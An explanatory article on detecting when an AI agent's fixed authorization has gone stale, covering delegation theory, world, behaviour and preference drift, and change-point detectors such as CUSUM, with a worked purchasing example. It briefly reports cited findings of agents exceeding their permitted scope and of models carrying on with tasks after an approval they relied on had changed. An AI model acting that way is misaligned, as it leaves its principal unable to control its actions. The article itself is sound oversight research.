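# Detecting when an AI agent's fixed authorization no longer fits the world or its principal's wishes

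## What it means for an AI agent's authorization to go out of date

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions, such as calling programs, querying databases, sending messages and placing orders. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Before the agent starts work, the principal gives it an authorization, a set of permissions and limits such as a list of approved suppliers and a maximum price. The agent may act under that authorization for weeks while prices, tools, laws and the principal's plans change. An authorization is stale when the principal, knowing present conditions, would no longer grant it as written.

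Firms give agents standing permissions because an agent that has to ask about everything saves little work. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page from a US government cybersecurity centre, describes the attraction as "autonomous decision-making with limited human supervision". Because supervision is limited, a permission can stop making sense without anyone noticing. Permissions also increasingly outlast the session in which somebody gave them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, counts an agent as always-on if its present behaviour depends on state from earlier sessions, even if it runs only once a day. The survey includes permissions and credentials in that state. It classified 435 works by six properties of stored state. Authority, meaning who or what permits a stored item to influence an action, was the rarest, with 72 works.

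*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses "principal" for five layers of a system: the human user, the company that deploys the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools they call. It treats only the human layer as the source of legitimate authority. Staleness concerns the principal who holds that original authority, because only that principal's wishes can make a grant right or wrong. When the user and the deploying company are different parties, their wishes can conflict, but in the example below a single firm is both.

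### A permitted set, chosen at one time

Economists model this arrangement as a principal facing an agent that knows more but may want something different. The principal cannot correct the difference with payments, so it names a set of options and lets the agent pick any of them. Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in 1980, and later work, including *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022), calls the set a delegation set. A close counterpart in security engineering is the "authorization envelope" described by Surapani and colleagues, a machine-checkable document that limits the operations, objects, recipients, time window and further delegation open to the agent for a task. Many real grants are much looser. A user who types "triage these tickets" has stated a goal, and the model has to infer which steps are permitted.

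One way to write down what the principal does when choosing a set A is:

V(A) = E[ u( c(A, s), s ) ]

Here s is the state of the world, such as the market price and the list of lawful suppliers. The function c(A, s) gives the action the principal expects the agent to pick from A in state s, and u measures how much the principal values that action in that state. E averages over the states the principal thinks possible, weighted by how likely each one seems. The principal grants a set with a high V, but the system keeps only the set. Somebody who reads the grant two months later finds a number and a list of names, but not the beliefs or preferences that once justified them.

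An authorization is out of date only when the principal would now choose a different one, because the likelihoods of different situations, the agent, or the principal's wishes have changed. An authorization can therefore fit a particular situation badly without being out of date. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) describes a cap so tight that in some states of the world both the principal and the agent would prefer a higher action. The cap can still be the best one to set, because an agent with more room would use it too often. A principal that encounters such a state has no reason to change the cap, since it accounted for such states when choosing it.

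*Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) studies a principal who does not know how likely each state is and so chooses the rule with the highest worst-case expected payoff over every possible distribution. Such a rule cannot go out of date merely because some states have become more common, though it still can if the principal's preferences change. A principal who does know something about the market gives up the benefit of that knowledge by choosing a rule this way. Most authorizations that people write rest on a belief about ordinary conditions.

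### A purchasing agent in three situations

Suppose a manufacturer lets an agent buy a component for up to $12 a unit without asking for approval. The market price is $10, and the extra $2 is meant to keep ordinary price movements from stopping production. On an order of 1,000 units, the firm can overpay by at most $2,000.

In case A, the market price falls to $6. The cap is still $12, so the agent may now pay double the market price, and the exposure on the same order is $6,000. The agent may not actually overpay, but the firm would not choose a $12 cap today.

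In case B, it becomes illegal to buy from an approved supplier, for example because a government sanctions it. The component still costs the same and arrives on time. One name on the supplier list is now wrong, but the rest of the authorization is fine.

In case C, the firm privately decides to leave the product line, so it no longer wants the component at any price. No market figure or law changes, and the agent keeps buying good parts at fair prices for a product the firm will not make.

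The definition of a stale authorization refers to what the principal *would* grant if it knew present conditions, and the cases show why. In cases A and B, the firm may not know about the change, so its silence isn't evidence that it still approves. In case C, the firm knows about the change but the agent doesn't. The definition also doesn't set an exact point at which an authorization becomes stale. At a market price of $9.90, a firm that likes round numbers would still set the cap at $12, but at $6 it would not. The authorization becomes stale somewhere between those prices, and anyone who builds a detector has to choose a specific threshold.

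A careful firm could have written a better rule, such as "no more than 20 percent above the market price", which would have prevented the damage in case A. Such a rule works for changes the firm foresaw and could tie to a published number, but it does not help in case C. The law has long recognised a similar difficulty with human agents. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Implied Termination* (2016) gives the example of an agent who is told to buy silver before its price doubles overnight.

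### World drift, behaviour drift and preference drift

The three ingredients of V(A) can each change while A stays the same.

World drift is a change in the conditions in which the agent acts, such as prices, tools, laws, or counterparties. Cases A and B are both examples, as is what Surapani and colleagues call tool-set drift, in which an agent approved to read a calendar later gains access to email or payments. Nobody has edited the agent's code, but the same grant now covers much more.

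Behaviour drift is a change in what the agent itself does under the same authorization. The manufacturer may have been comfortable with a $12 cap because its agent used to haggle. If the agent's developer replaces the underlying model, or the agent stores a lesson such as "accept the first quote below the cap", the firm faces a different c(A, s) and might want a lower cap even though the market has not moved. Zhang and Zhang (2026) discuss this problem at length in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* and list changes to an agent's memory, instructions, skills, workflow and sub-agents that can leave an old authorization based on an evaluation of a system that no longer exists. They also point out that the context can change while the agent stays identical, as when a coding agent moves from editing and testing to publishing its work, which has more serious consequences. They count a new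 tool as part of the agent, whereas the definition of world drift used here places it outside the agent.

Preference drift is a change in what the principal wants, as in case C. Zhang and Zhang exclude it, saying they do not try to infer a user's hidden intent. Surapani and colleagues come closer to covering it with "authorization decay", in which a once-valid authority becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous. The causes they list include the task being completed, an object becoming more or less sensitive, and the user changing instructions. A changed instruction reaches the system as a message, so it is easier to detect than the change in case C, which comes with no message.

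The kinds of drift can occur together, and one can cause another. For example, a price collapse may lead the firm to leave the product line. The kinds are still worth separating because they leave traces in different places. World drift appears in market data or legal notices, behaviour drift appears in the agent's own logs, and preference drift may leave no trace outside the principal's offices.

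There is some evidence that approvals outlast the facts behind them. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects seventeen security advisories from three deployed agent products. In five of them, an approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed, such as a script that somebody rewrote after the user had approved running it. Santos-Grueiro also tested five language models on tasks in which an approval, or a fact behind it, changed partway through. Without any signal of the change, all five mostly went on to complete the task. It would therefore be unwise to rely on the agent to notice such changes by itself.

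### Other things people call authorization drift

The terminology is unsettled, and several related problems have similar names. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use "authorization drift" for agents that exceed their permitted scope while pursuing a user's goal. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use "constraint drift" for a rule's loss of practical force as several agents summarise and hand on their work. In both cases, the system departs from a grant that may still be sound. When an authorization is stale, the agent can follow the grant exactly and still do what the principal would no longer allow.

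Two other uses concern routine permission management. Nordic APIs' *How to Manage Privilege Drift in Multi-Agent Systems* describes permissions that pile up as developers extend an agent, and Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security When Authorization Outlives Intent* describes credentials that stay active for months after everyone has forgotten them. A forgotten credential is often stale in the sense used here too, because its owner probably wouldn't issue it again. But an administrator can find it by checking when anyone last used it, and that check would miss the purchasing agent's authorization, which is used every day.

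"Stale authorization" has a narrower engineering meaning. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), each request carries a version number for the authority behind it, and a checkpoint rejects the request if that number no longer matches the current one. This catches requests prepared under rules that somebody has since replaced, but it misses a grant that has gone out of date without anyone changing it, as in all three purchasing cases.

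### What a drift detector does

A drift detector monitors a stream of data and raises an alarm when the data no longer seem to come from the same distribution as before. The unknown time at which the distribution changes is the change point. *Learning under Concept Drift*, a review by Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), divides drift detection into four stages, which might run as follows for the purchasing agent. The detector collects a batch of recent price quotes, because a single quote carries too little information. It may then reduce the batch to the features that matter most, a step the review treats as optional. Next it measures how far the batch lies from a reference batch, perhaps as the difference between this month's average quote and the average in the month when the firm set the cap. Finally, it tests whether a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance, and raises an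 alarm if not.

Such a detector can raise a false alarm, meaning an alarm when no relevant change has occurred, or it can take too long to detect a real change. Detection delay is the number of observations between the change and the alarm. If the price falls at quote 200 and the alarm comes at quote 212, the delay is 12. The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length (ARL), the expected number of observations between them when nothing has changed. At one quote a day and an ARL of 500, the firm can expect a false alarm about every 500 days, or about every five days if it has a hundred such agents. Raising the alarm threshold lengthens the ARL but generally also lengthens the delay.

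The ARL only covers false alarms raised when nothing has changed. A purchasing manager would also regard an alarm as false if it was set off by a change that did not matter, such as the firm doubling its order size. A detector with an impressive ARL can still raise a great many alarms of that sort.

Whether a change matters depends partly on which part of the data it affects. Write X for the recorded features of a purchase and y for its label, the later-known fact of whether it turned out well or badly. Lu and colleagues define concept drift as a change in the joint distribution of the two, and split that distribution into two factors:

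Pₜ(X, y) = Pₜ(X) × Pₜ(y | X)

If only the first factor changes, which is called virtual drift, the inputs look different but any given input leads to the same outcomes as before. A change in the second factor is called real drift (Lu and colleagues say "actual"), and it means that the same input now leads to different outcomes. In practice, both factors often change at once.

Case B is real drift with the inputs unchanged, at least at first. An order from the sanctioned supplier has the same price, quantity and delivery date as last month's, but it was a good purchase then and is a bad one now. Case C is the same, except that every purchase turns bad. Lu and colleagues mention that drift may come from hidden variables that nobody can measure directly, and the firm's private decision is a clear example. A detector that reads only X cannot detect the drift in case C, however well its makers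 tune it.

Case A is less obvious because its classification depends on which prices the log records. If the log records the price paid but not the market price, a purchase at $11 used to be acceptable and is now a bad deal, so the drift is real, and the inputs also shift as quotes fall. If the log records both prices, the drift is virtual, because paying $11 in a $6 market was always a bad deal but had never come up, so only the inputs have changed. Virtual drift can still make an authorization out of date, although in the machine-learning literature it often sounds like the milder kind because it leaves the boundary between good and bad cases where it was. A flat $12 cap was a fair stand-in for "do not overpay" only while the market stayed near $10.

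Drift also varies in speed and pattern. Lu and colleagues distinguish sudden drift, incremental drift that passes through intermediate values, gradual drift in which the old and new patterns alternate for a while, and recurring drift in which an old pattern returns. A sanctions order is a sudden change, but a price may slide from $10 to $6 over a quarter without the cap clearly ceasing to fit on any single day.

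Asking the principal before each action would make statistical detectors of this kind unnecessary, but Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests cause fatigue and blanket approvals. There are four main views on whether such detectors can signal that an authorization has gone stale before harm occurs. Specialists in change-point detection would watch the data and raise an alarm soon after their distribution changes, at a false-alarm rate chosen in advance. Other statisticians would ignore harmless changes and monitor only for shifts that raise the expected loss from the system's actions above a stated tolerance. Many security engineers would rather not depend on detection, so they let authority lapse at a scheduled renewal unless the principal confirms it, or have the system recheck the grant's conditions before it acts. The fourth view is that the agent should stop treating the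 old grant as the standard and act on what the principal wants now, asking when it is unsure.

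## Change-point detection as early warning at a chosen false-alarm rate

An authorization usually gives no sign that it has gone stale, and other engineered systems can fail in the same silent way. Mahmood, Salehi and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management*, simulated a radio transmitter that predicts an upper bound on interference and reserves capacity to match. They trained the predictor once and never updated it. While conditions were stable, interference stayed under the bound in 96.5 percent of time slots. In their main drift scenarios, that figure fell to between 59 and 75 percent, though the predictor's outputs still looked plausible.

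Specialists in change-point detection would attach an alarm to data the manufacturer already has, such as daily price quotes. Raising the alarm threshold by one unit multiplies the guaranteed time between false alarms by about 2.7 but adds only a fixed number of observations to the detection delay. As Mahmood and colleagues put it, false alarms become "exponentially rare at linear cost in delay". A principal who dislikes interruptions can therefore make false alarms much rarer with a fairly small increase in delay, provided the change is large enough to show up quickly.

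### CUSUM on eleven price quotes

The best-known detector is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It needs two probability distributions, f₀ for the data before the change and f₁ for the data after it. Suppose the manufacturer's price quotes are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of $10 and a standard deviation of $1. The firm wants to detect a fall in the mean to $9, with the standard deviation unchanged.

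For each new quote x, CUSUM computes the log-likelihood ratio, ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ). The ratio inside the logarithm is how many times more probable the quote would be after the fall than before it. For these two distributions the algebra collapses to something very simple:

ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ) = 9.5 − x

A quote of $8.70 therefore contributes +0.8, because it is about 2.2 times (e to the power 0.8) more probable at an average of $9 than at $10. A quote of $10.30 contributes −0.8. CUSUM adds these contributions up and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative:

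Wₙ = max( 0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln( f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ) ) ), with W₀ = 0

The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold h. Without the reset, months of ordinary quotes would push W far below zero, so W would take much longer to reach h after a real fall.

Here are eleven invented quotes with h set to 4. The average price falls from $10 to $9 at quote 5.

| Quote | Price | Contribution | Running sum W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
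| 1 | $10.30 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | $9.10 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | $10.60 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 4 | $9.80 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | $8.70 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | $9.40 | +0.1 | 0.9 |
| 7 | $8.20 | +1.3 | 2.2 |
| 8 | $9.90 | −0.4 | 1.8 |
| 9 | $8.50 | +1.0 | 2.8 |
| 10 | $8.60 | +0.9 | 3.7 |
| 11 | $8.90 | +0.6 | 4.3 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at quote 11, a delay of six quotes. The table shows that the sum was last at zero after quote 4, so the change probably began about then. That estimate would help a purchasing manager decide which orders to look at again.

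No quote in the table is as much as two standard deviations below $10. A Shewhart chart, an older inspection method that compares each measurement on its own with fixed limits, would therefore not have raised an alarm with limits at two or three standard deviations. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, attribute this weakness to the loss of information from past observations. They also note that, for a given false-alarm rate, the Shewhart chart has the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens. The two methods would hardly differ on a price collapse, but CUSUM does much better on small, persistent changes.

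### What a quieter alarm costs in delay

A betting argument explains where the false-alarm guarantee comes from. Imagine that the average price never changes, and that each day a new gambler arrives with $1 and bets all of it, day after day, on the theory that the price fell that morning. Each quote multiplies every gambler's money by f₁(x)/f₀(x). Such bets are fair when the price has not changed, so after n days the n gamblers together hold $n on average. When CUSUM raises its alarm, the luckiest of them holds at least e^h dollars. The group can average that much only if at least e^h gamblers have arrived on average, which gives:

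ARL ≥ e^h

*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) gives the formal version of this argument for a close relative of CUSUM. The example's threshold of 4 guarantees the firm an average of at least 55 quotes between false alarms. A threshold of 9.21, the natural logarithm of 10,000, raises that minimum to 10,000.

The delay depends on how fast the sum climbs after the change. Its average step is then the KL divergence, the average evidence per observation that the data come from the new distribution and not the old one:

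KL = E₁[ ln( f₁(X) / f₀(X) ) ]

E₁ averages over the new distribution. If both distributions are normal with the same spread, KL works out at δ²/2, where δ is the size of the shift in standard deviations. In the example δ is 1, so the sum climbs by 0.5 per quote on average after the fall. Before the fall it loses 0.5 per quote on average, which is why it keeps returning to zero. A sum that has to reach h in steps of KL needs about h/KL observations, and setting h to ln(ARL) gives the first-order delay:

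detection delay ≈ ln(ARL) / KL

Raising the ARL from 10,000 to one million delays detection by about nine more quotes when the shift is one standard deviation, which is the case advocates of detectors have in mind. When the shift is a tenth of a standard deviation, the same increase delays detection by about 920 more quotes. The delay grows linearly with the logarithm of the ARL in both cases, but the slope is 1/KL, and KL shrinks with the square of the shift.

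The table below works out the delay for an ARL of 10,000.

| Shift in the mean | KL per observation | First-order delay, ln(ARL)/KL | Delay from a finer formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | 18 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 | 49 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 460 | 217 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,840 | 605 |

The relative error of the first-order figures vanishes only as the ARL grows without limit. At an ARL of 10,000 they overstate the detection delay, and badly so for faint shifts, mainly because e^h is only a lower bound on the ARL. In the eleven-quote example, the bound is 55 but CUSUM's real ARL is about 340. A firm that wants an ARL of 10,000 can therefore set a threshold below 9.21 and detect a shift sooner. The last column uses a standard correction for normal data. With b = h + 1.166δ, the ARL is about (e^b − b − 1)/KL and the delay is about (b − 1 + e^−b)/KL.

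Veeravalli and Banerjee's formula for a related detector also overstated the delay when they compared it with simulations of a shift of one standard deviation. With a 12 percent chance of a false alarm, the formula gave a delay of 10.3 observations, and the simulation gave 6.9. When that chance was below one in 100,000, the formula gave 30.2 and the simulation gave 27.6.

Individual runs also vary a great deal around these averages, so a single run is a poor guide to what to expect on average. Xie and colleagues show one simulated stream with a shift of 0.1 standard deviations at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raises the alarm after 60 observations, but with a threshold of 1 it raises a false alarm at observation 112. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a run with a shift of the same size, and a different detector takes about 500 observations to raise the alarm.

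At one quote a day, the finer formula gives a delay of about two weeks for a shift of one standard deviation and seven weeks for half of one. For a tenth of a standard deviation, the delay is about 20 months, much longer than most of these authorizations would last. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes the same pattern in market monitoring, with long delays for faint changes and short ones otherwise. The fall from $10 to $6 in Case A, which would make nearly any firm rewrite its cap, is easy to detect. It is a fall of four standard deviations, with a KL of 8, so a CUSUM designed for it would need only one or two quotes, even with an ARL of 27 years of daily quotes.

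A faint shift can waste more money than a large one because the agent keeps buying for longer before the alarm. If the agent buys one unit a day and overpays by the full size of the fall, it wastes about $15 before the alarm when the price falls by $1, and about $60 when it falls by ten cents. The delay grows with the inverse square of the shift, while the daily loss shrinks only in proportion to it. However, a ten-cent fall would not make the authorization stale, so the firm might not mind.

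*Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that, for a high threshold, the waiting time to a false alarm is close to exponential, so the ARL alone describes its distribution. With an ARL of 10,000 quotes, the chance of a false alarm is about 10 percent in the first 1,000 quotes and the same in any later stretch of 1,000, so false alarms do not cluster early.

### From Page's inspection scheme to an optimality theorem

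E. S. Page designed CUSUM as a scheme that inspectors could run easily, and he introduced the average run length (ARL) to judge it. He pointed out that the ARL measures the expense of false alarms when output is satisfactory, and when output is poor it measures the delay, and therefore the scrap produced, before anyone steps in. Page did not prove that CUSUM was optimal.

Albert Shiryaev approached the matter from probability theory in the early 1960s. He treated the change point as random, with the same small chance ρ of arriving at each observation, and asked for the rule with the shortest average delay among those that keep the probability of a false alarm below a chosen level. As Karunamuni and Zhang, in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, summarise the answer, the observer should stop as soon as the posterior probability that the change has occurred passes a fixed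 level. If p is the current probability and L is the likelihood ratio of the next observation, the update has two steps:

q = p + (1 − p)ρ

new p = qL / ( qL + 1 − q )

Suppose the firm thinks there is a 1 percent chance each day that the price level falls, and p starts at zero. A quote of $8.70 has a likelihood ratio of 2.2, so p rises to about 2.2 percent. It takes a run of such quotes to raise p to, say, 95 percent.

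Shiryaev's version, unlike CUSUM, takes account of how often such changes tend to happen, expressed as a daily probability ρ. With a false-alarm probability of α, its first-order delay is |ln α| / (KL + |ln(1 − ρ)|). For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations and a ρ of 1 percent, the prior adds 0.010 per day to the denominator and the quotes add only 0.005. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that when the data carry almost no information, the best rule ignores them and raises the alarm on a date fixed in advance, which is very like an expiry date.

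Often nobody has a defensible value for ρ. Gary Lorden did much of his early work on change detection with engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) recount in *Beyond boundaries*, and he dropped the prior altogether. His criterion is a worst case. For a detector that stops at time T, take the change time n and the history before it that together make the expected delay longest:

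D(T) = the largest value, over every n and every history x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, of Eₙ[ (T − n)⁺ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ ]

Here Eₙ is the expectation when the change happens at n, and the superscript plus sign means that an alarm before the change counts as zero delay. The task is to minimise D(T) among detectors whose ARL is at least a chosen number. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proposed simple, asymptotically optimal rules, including CUSUM. *Detecting a Change in Regression* also credits Lorden with a lower bound on the delay for a given ARL. To first order that bound is ln(ARL)/KL, so the formula in the last section is a limit on every detector with that ARL.

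For CUSUM, the worst moment for a change is when the running sum is at zero, because a positive sum is already closer to the alarm threshold. Some statisticians consider Lorden's criterion, which assumes the worst case, too pessimistic, and Moshe Pollak proposed one that averages over the possible histories before the change. Veeravalli and Banerjee suggest Lorden's criterion for an adversary who can watch the data and pick the most damaging moment, and Pollak's for one who knows how the detector performs but cannot see the data. Market prices do not change in order to evade detection, but a supplier who can guess when the firm's alarm is least sensitive might time a change for that moment.

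Lorden had shown that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal under his criterion. Fifteen years later, Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that it is exactly optimal under that criterion for every ARL above one. This is an unusually strong result for a procedure devised as a rule of thumb, but it rests on strong assumptions that the observations are independent and that the distributions before and after the change are known.

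Which detector is best depends on the criterion. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure adds up the money of all the gamblers in the betting argument, while CUSUM uses only the richest gambler's. Shiryaev-Roberts is optimal when the change lies far in the future and the observer restarts the detector after each of many false alarms, which describes a long-lived authorization fairly well. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) computed both kinds of delay for normal data and found that the choice of procedure matters much only for small changes. A firm deciding what to monitor can probably leave the choice between the two until last.

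### When nobody knows what the change will look like

The obvious objection is that a firm can estimate the distribution of today's prices from its records but doesn't know what the distribution will be next quarter.

In practice, a wrong guess about f₁ does fairly little harm as long as the guessed change is smaller than the real one. Suppose the CUSUM is designed for a fall to $9, with a threshold of 9.21. If the price falls to $6 instead, the sum climbs by an average of 3.5 a quote and the alarm comes after about three quotes. If the price falls only to $9.50, the average contribution is zero and the alarm takes roughly 110 quotes. For a fall to $9.70 it takes about 730. The sensible f₁ is therefore the smallest change that would make the firm rewrite the authorization. The firm has to decide on that size anyway, because the definition of staleness leaves it open. A CUSUM designed for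 a fall will almost never react to a rise, so the firm would need a second one to detect rises.

A more general remedy is the generalised likelihood ratio, or GLR. At every step it searches over all possible change times and all possible new distributions in a family, picks the combination that fits best, and raises the alarm if the evidence for it passes a threshold. For normal data with a known spread, a run of m recent quotes whose average lies d standard deviations from the old mean gives evidence of m × d²/2. The last seven quotes in the example average $8.89, which gives 7 × 1.11² / 2, or about 4.3. CUSUM reached the same total using a correct guess of the new distribution. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that, for a standard class of distributions, GLR has the same first-order delay as a CUSUM that knows the new distribution. A variant that averages over possible changes instead of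 maximising does equally well.

So not knowing f₁ does little harm in the long run, at least when the firm can name the right family. GLR does take more computation, because it has no simple running sum and must keep going back over old data. The statistician T. L. Lai reduced this computation with versions that use only a sliding window, and *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews the body of work to which they belong. Uncertainty about f₀ is a separate problem, since a false-alarm rate means little if nobody is sure what the data look like when nothing has changed. *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) reverses the usual problem by fixing the longest acceptable delay for a given new distribution and then making false alarms as rare as possible. Some principals may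 find it easier to state their wishes that way, for example as "I must hear within ten days if the price halves".

Machine-learning engineers more often use detectors that do not ask for f₁ at all. Three of them turn up constantly.

**Page-Hinkley** is the method closest to CUSUM. To catch a fall, it takes the average of all quotes so far and subtracts the new quote and a small tolerance. It adds up the results and raises an alarm when the total has risen more than a threshold λ above its lowest point so far. If the running average stayed at $10 and the tolerance were $0.50, each contribution would be 10 − x − 0.5, the same as the 9.5 − x in the CUSUM example. Page-Hinkley estimates the old mean instead of requiring it to be known. It assumes that the change shows up in the mean and that the data were stable long enough for the average to settle. The user picks the tolerance and λ by hand,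 so the e^h guarantee no longer applies automatically. If the price falls slowly enough, the running average falls with it, which removes much of the evidence of a change.

**ADWIN**, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values and tries the ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit ε, ADWIN reports a change and drops the older data. When nothing is happening the window grows, so the test becomes more sensitive. In its basic form the limit is

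ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total and δ is here the chosen chance of a false alarm at any one step. The formula assumes independent values between 0 and 1 but no particular distribution, and that generality makes it cautious. With 100 values in each part and δ at 1 percent, the averages must differ by 0.34. If the values record whether each purchase was bad, the share of bad purchases would have to jump by 34 percentage points. With 1,000 in each part, 12 points are enough. Working versions use a tighter limit that takes the variance into account. Mahmood and colleagues point out that the standard form tests only the mean of a single number, so quotes that become wildly erratic around an unchanged average would generally get past it.

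**DDM**, the Drift Detection Method that João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, monitors the error rate and needs every action labeled as a mistake or not. After i actions, of which a share p were mistakes, it computes the standard error s = √( p(1 − p)/i ). It stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s exceeds p_min + 2s_min and declares drift when p + s exceeds p_min + 3s_min. The method assumes that errors are independent and that the error rate holds steady or falls while the world is stable.

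Suppose 5 percent of the agent's first 400 purchases were bad, and then the rate jumps to 20 percent. DDM signals drift after about 65 more purchases, 13 of them bad. If the jump comes after 4,000 purchases instead, DDM takes about 190 more, because new failures raise the overall failure rate more slowly after a longer good record.

DDM repeats its comparison after every action, so its overall chance of a false alarm is higher than the roughly one in a thousand that three standard errors implies for a single comparison. Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020) explain in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers* that a test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, run on 60 independent windows of unchanged data, has about a 95 percent chance of giving at least one. They recommend a change-point model that tries every split of the history, as ADWIN does, but raises its critical values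 over time so that the chance of a false alarm at each step, given none so far, stays at a chosen level. If the model compares the two sides of each split with a test that assumes no particular distribution, the firm can choose the ARL without knowing f₀ or f₁, though it will usually wait longer to detect a change than if it knew them. Ackerman and colleagues also argue that an ARL of 100 may be useless where real changes are rare, because most alarms would be false, and mention 5,000 as a figure that a trustworthy alarm might need.

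A more basic drawback of DDM as an early warning is that it needs errors to occur first. Mahmood and colleagues rejected it for their transmitter because errors there are rare and come late, and because relying on them would mean suffering the failures the system exists to prevent. Much the same applies to the purchasing agent. Thirteen bad purchases are tolerable if each means overpaying by a dollar, but not if each is a payment to a sanctioned supplier. CUSUM on market prices needs no labels, so it can raise an alarm before the agent has overpaid for anything.

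### Letting the threshold adapt

All these detectors need someone to choose a threshold, and most users choose it once. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, argue that choosing it only once is a mistake. They study prediction models that retrain after each alarm, and they measure success by prediction accuracy, not by delay or false alarms. They prove that, on this measure, even a detector with no delay and no false alarms can give worse results than an imperfect one. A model that retrains after a very slight change may lose useful knowledge and gain almost nothing.

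After each alarm, their algorithm runs three copies of the model side by side for a fixed number of data batches. One is retrained as if the alarm had come a batch earlier, one is retrained on the current batch, and one is left unchanged, as if the alarm were false. If the early copy predicts best, the algorithm lowers the threshold to the level the statistic had reached one batch before the alarm. If the unchanged copy predicts best, it raises the threshold to just above the level that set off the alarm. Otherwise, the threshold stays the same. On a dataset of airline flights, this cut one standard detector's alarms from 36 to 3 and raised accuracy from 49 to 58 percent.

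The paper also proves that the best changing threshold does at least as well as the best fixed one. This result is weaker than it seems, because a strategy that may change its threshold can also keep it fixed. The theorem also compares the best choices in hindsight, which no algorithm can count on finding as the data arrive. The evidence that adaptation helps in practice comes from the experiments.

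The method would be hard to apply to authorizations. The trial works because each copy of the model soon gets a score, but a stream of prices doesn't show which of three spending caps the firm would have preferred. The principal's replies to alarms could substitute for these scores. If the firm reviews the grant after an alarm and renews it unchanged, the detector was probably too sensitive, whereas a reply of "this should have come sooner" suggests it wasn't sensitive enough. At an ARL in the thousands, though, there would be very few replies to learn from. Adjusting the threshold in response to events also means that the false-alarm rate the principal chose in advance is no longer guaranteed, unless somebody works out a new guarantee for the whole procedure.

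### Dependent and seasonal data

The calculations so far treat each quote as independent of the others, but a supplier that quotes low today will probably quote low tomorrow as well. Xie and colleagues list such dependence among the main ways modern data depart from the classical theory.

Suppose the correlation between one day's quote and the next is 0.5, and it halves with each extra day between quotes. An ordinary low patch then lasts for several days, and CUSUM counts each of those days as new evidence of a fall. By a rough calculation, the exponent in the ARL shrinks to a third of its size. The threshold of 9.21, which guaranteed at least 10,000 quotes between false alarms, would then give a number in the low hundreds. The firm couldn't detect this from the formula, which would still give 10,000.

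Lai extended CUSUM to dependent data by replacing each distribution with a conditional one, in this case the distribution of the next quote given all the earlier ones. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that the bound ARL ≥ e^h still holds and that, under fairly general conditions, the first-order delay is again h divided by the average evidence per observation. For the purchasing agent, this means the firm forecasts each day's quote from the previous one and feeds CUSUM the difference between the forecast and the actual quote.

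The false-alarm guarantee then holds again, but detection is slower. Once the price has fallen, the firm uses yesterday's low quote to forecast today's, so with a correlation of 0.5, only half of the fall counts as a surprise. The KL divergence for a shift of one standard deviation drops from 0.5 to about 0.17, and the first-order delay rises from 18 quotes to 55. Collecting quotes hourly instead of daily has the same limitation, because quotes an hour apart contain mostly the same information. The delays in the table are therefore better read as numbers of *independent* observations, which can be far fewer than the rows in a log.

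All this assumes that the firm has modeled the dependence correctly. Mahmood and colleagues, whose interference data are also correlated over time, avoid specifying a full model. They sort the interference into levels and use a version of CUSUM to monitor how often it moves from each level to every other, compared with a reference period. The baseline therefore includes ordinary persistence. This approach needs enough data from before any change to estimate all the transition rates. A newly authorized agent may not have that much in its own logs, but a public price series would often go back far enough.

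Accounting for seasonal patterns requires an even longer record. If the component gets cheaper every summer and the firm estimated f₀ in spring, CUSUM will raise an alarm every June. The firm can subtract the usual seasonal pattern first, but it needs at least a couple of years of prices to learn that pattern, which may also shift. The June alarm does not count as a false alarm, because the distribution did change, but a firm that allowed for the summer dip when it set its cap would consider it a waste of time.

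## Monitoring only for shifts that raise the rate of harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that many shifts are benign, so a monitor should raise an alarm only when the system's expected loss has risen by more than a tolerance its owner chose beforehand. They also require that checking after every action not inflate the rate of false alarms.

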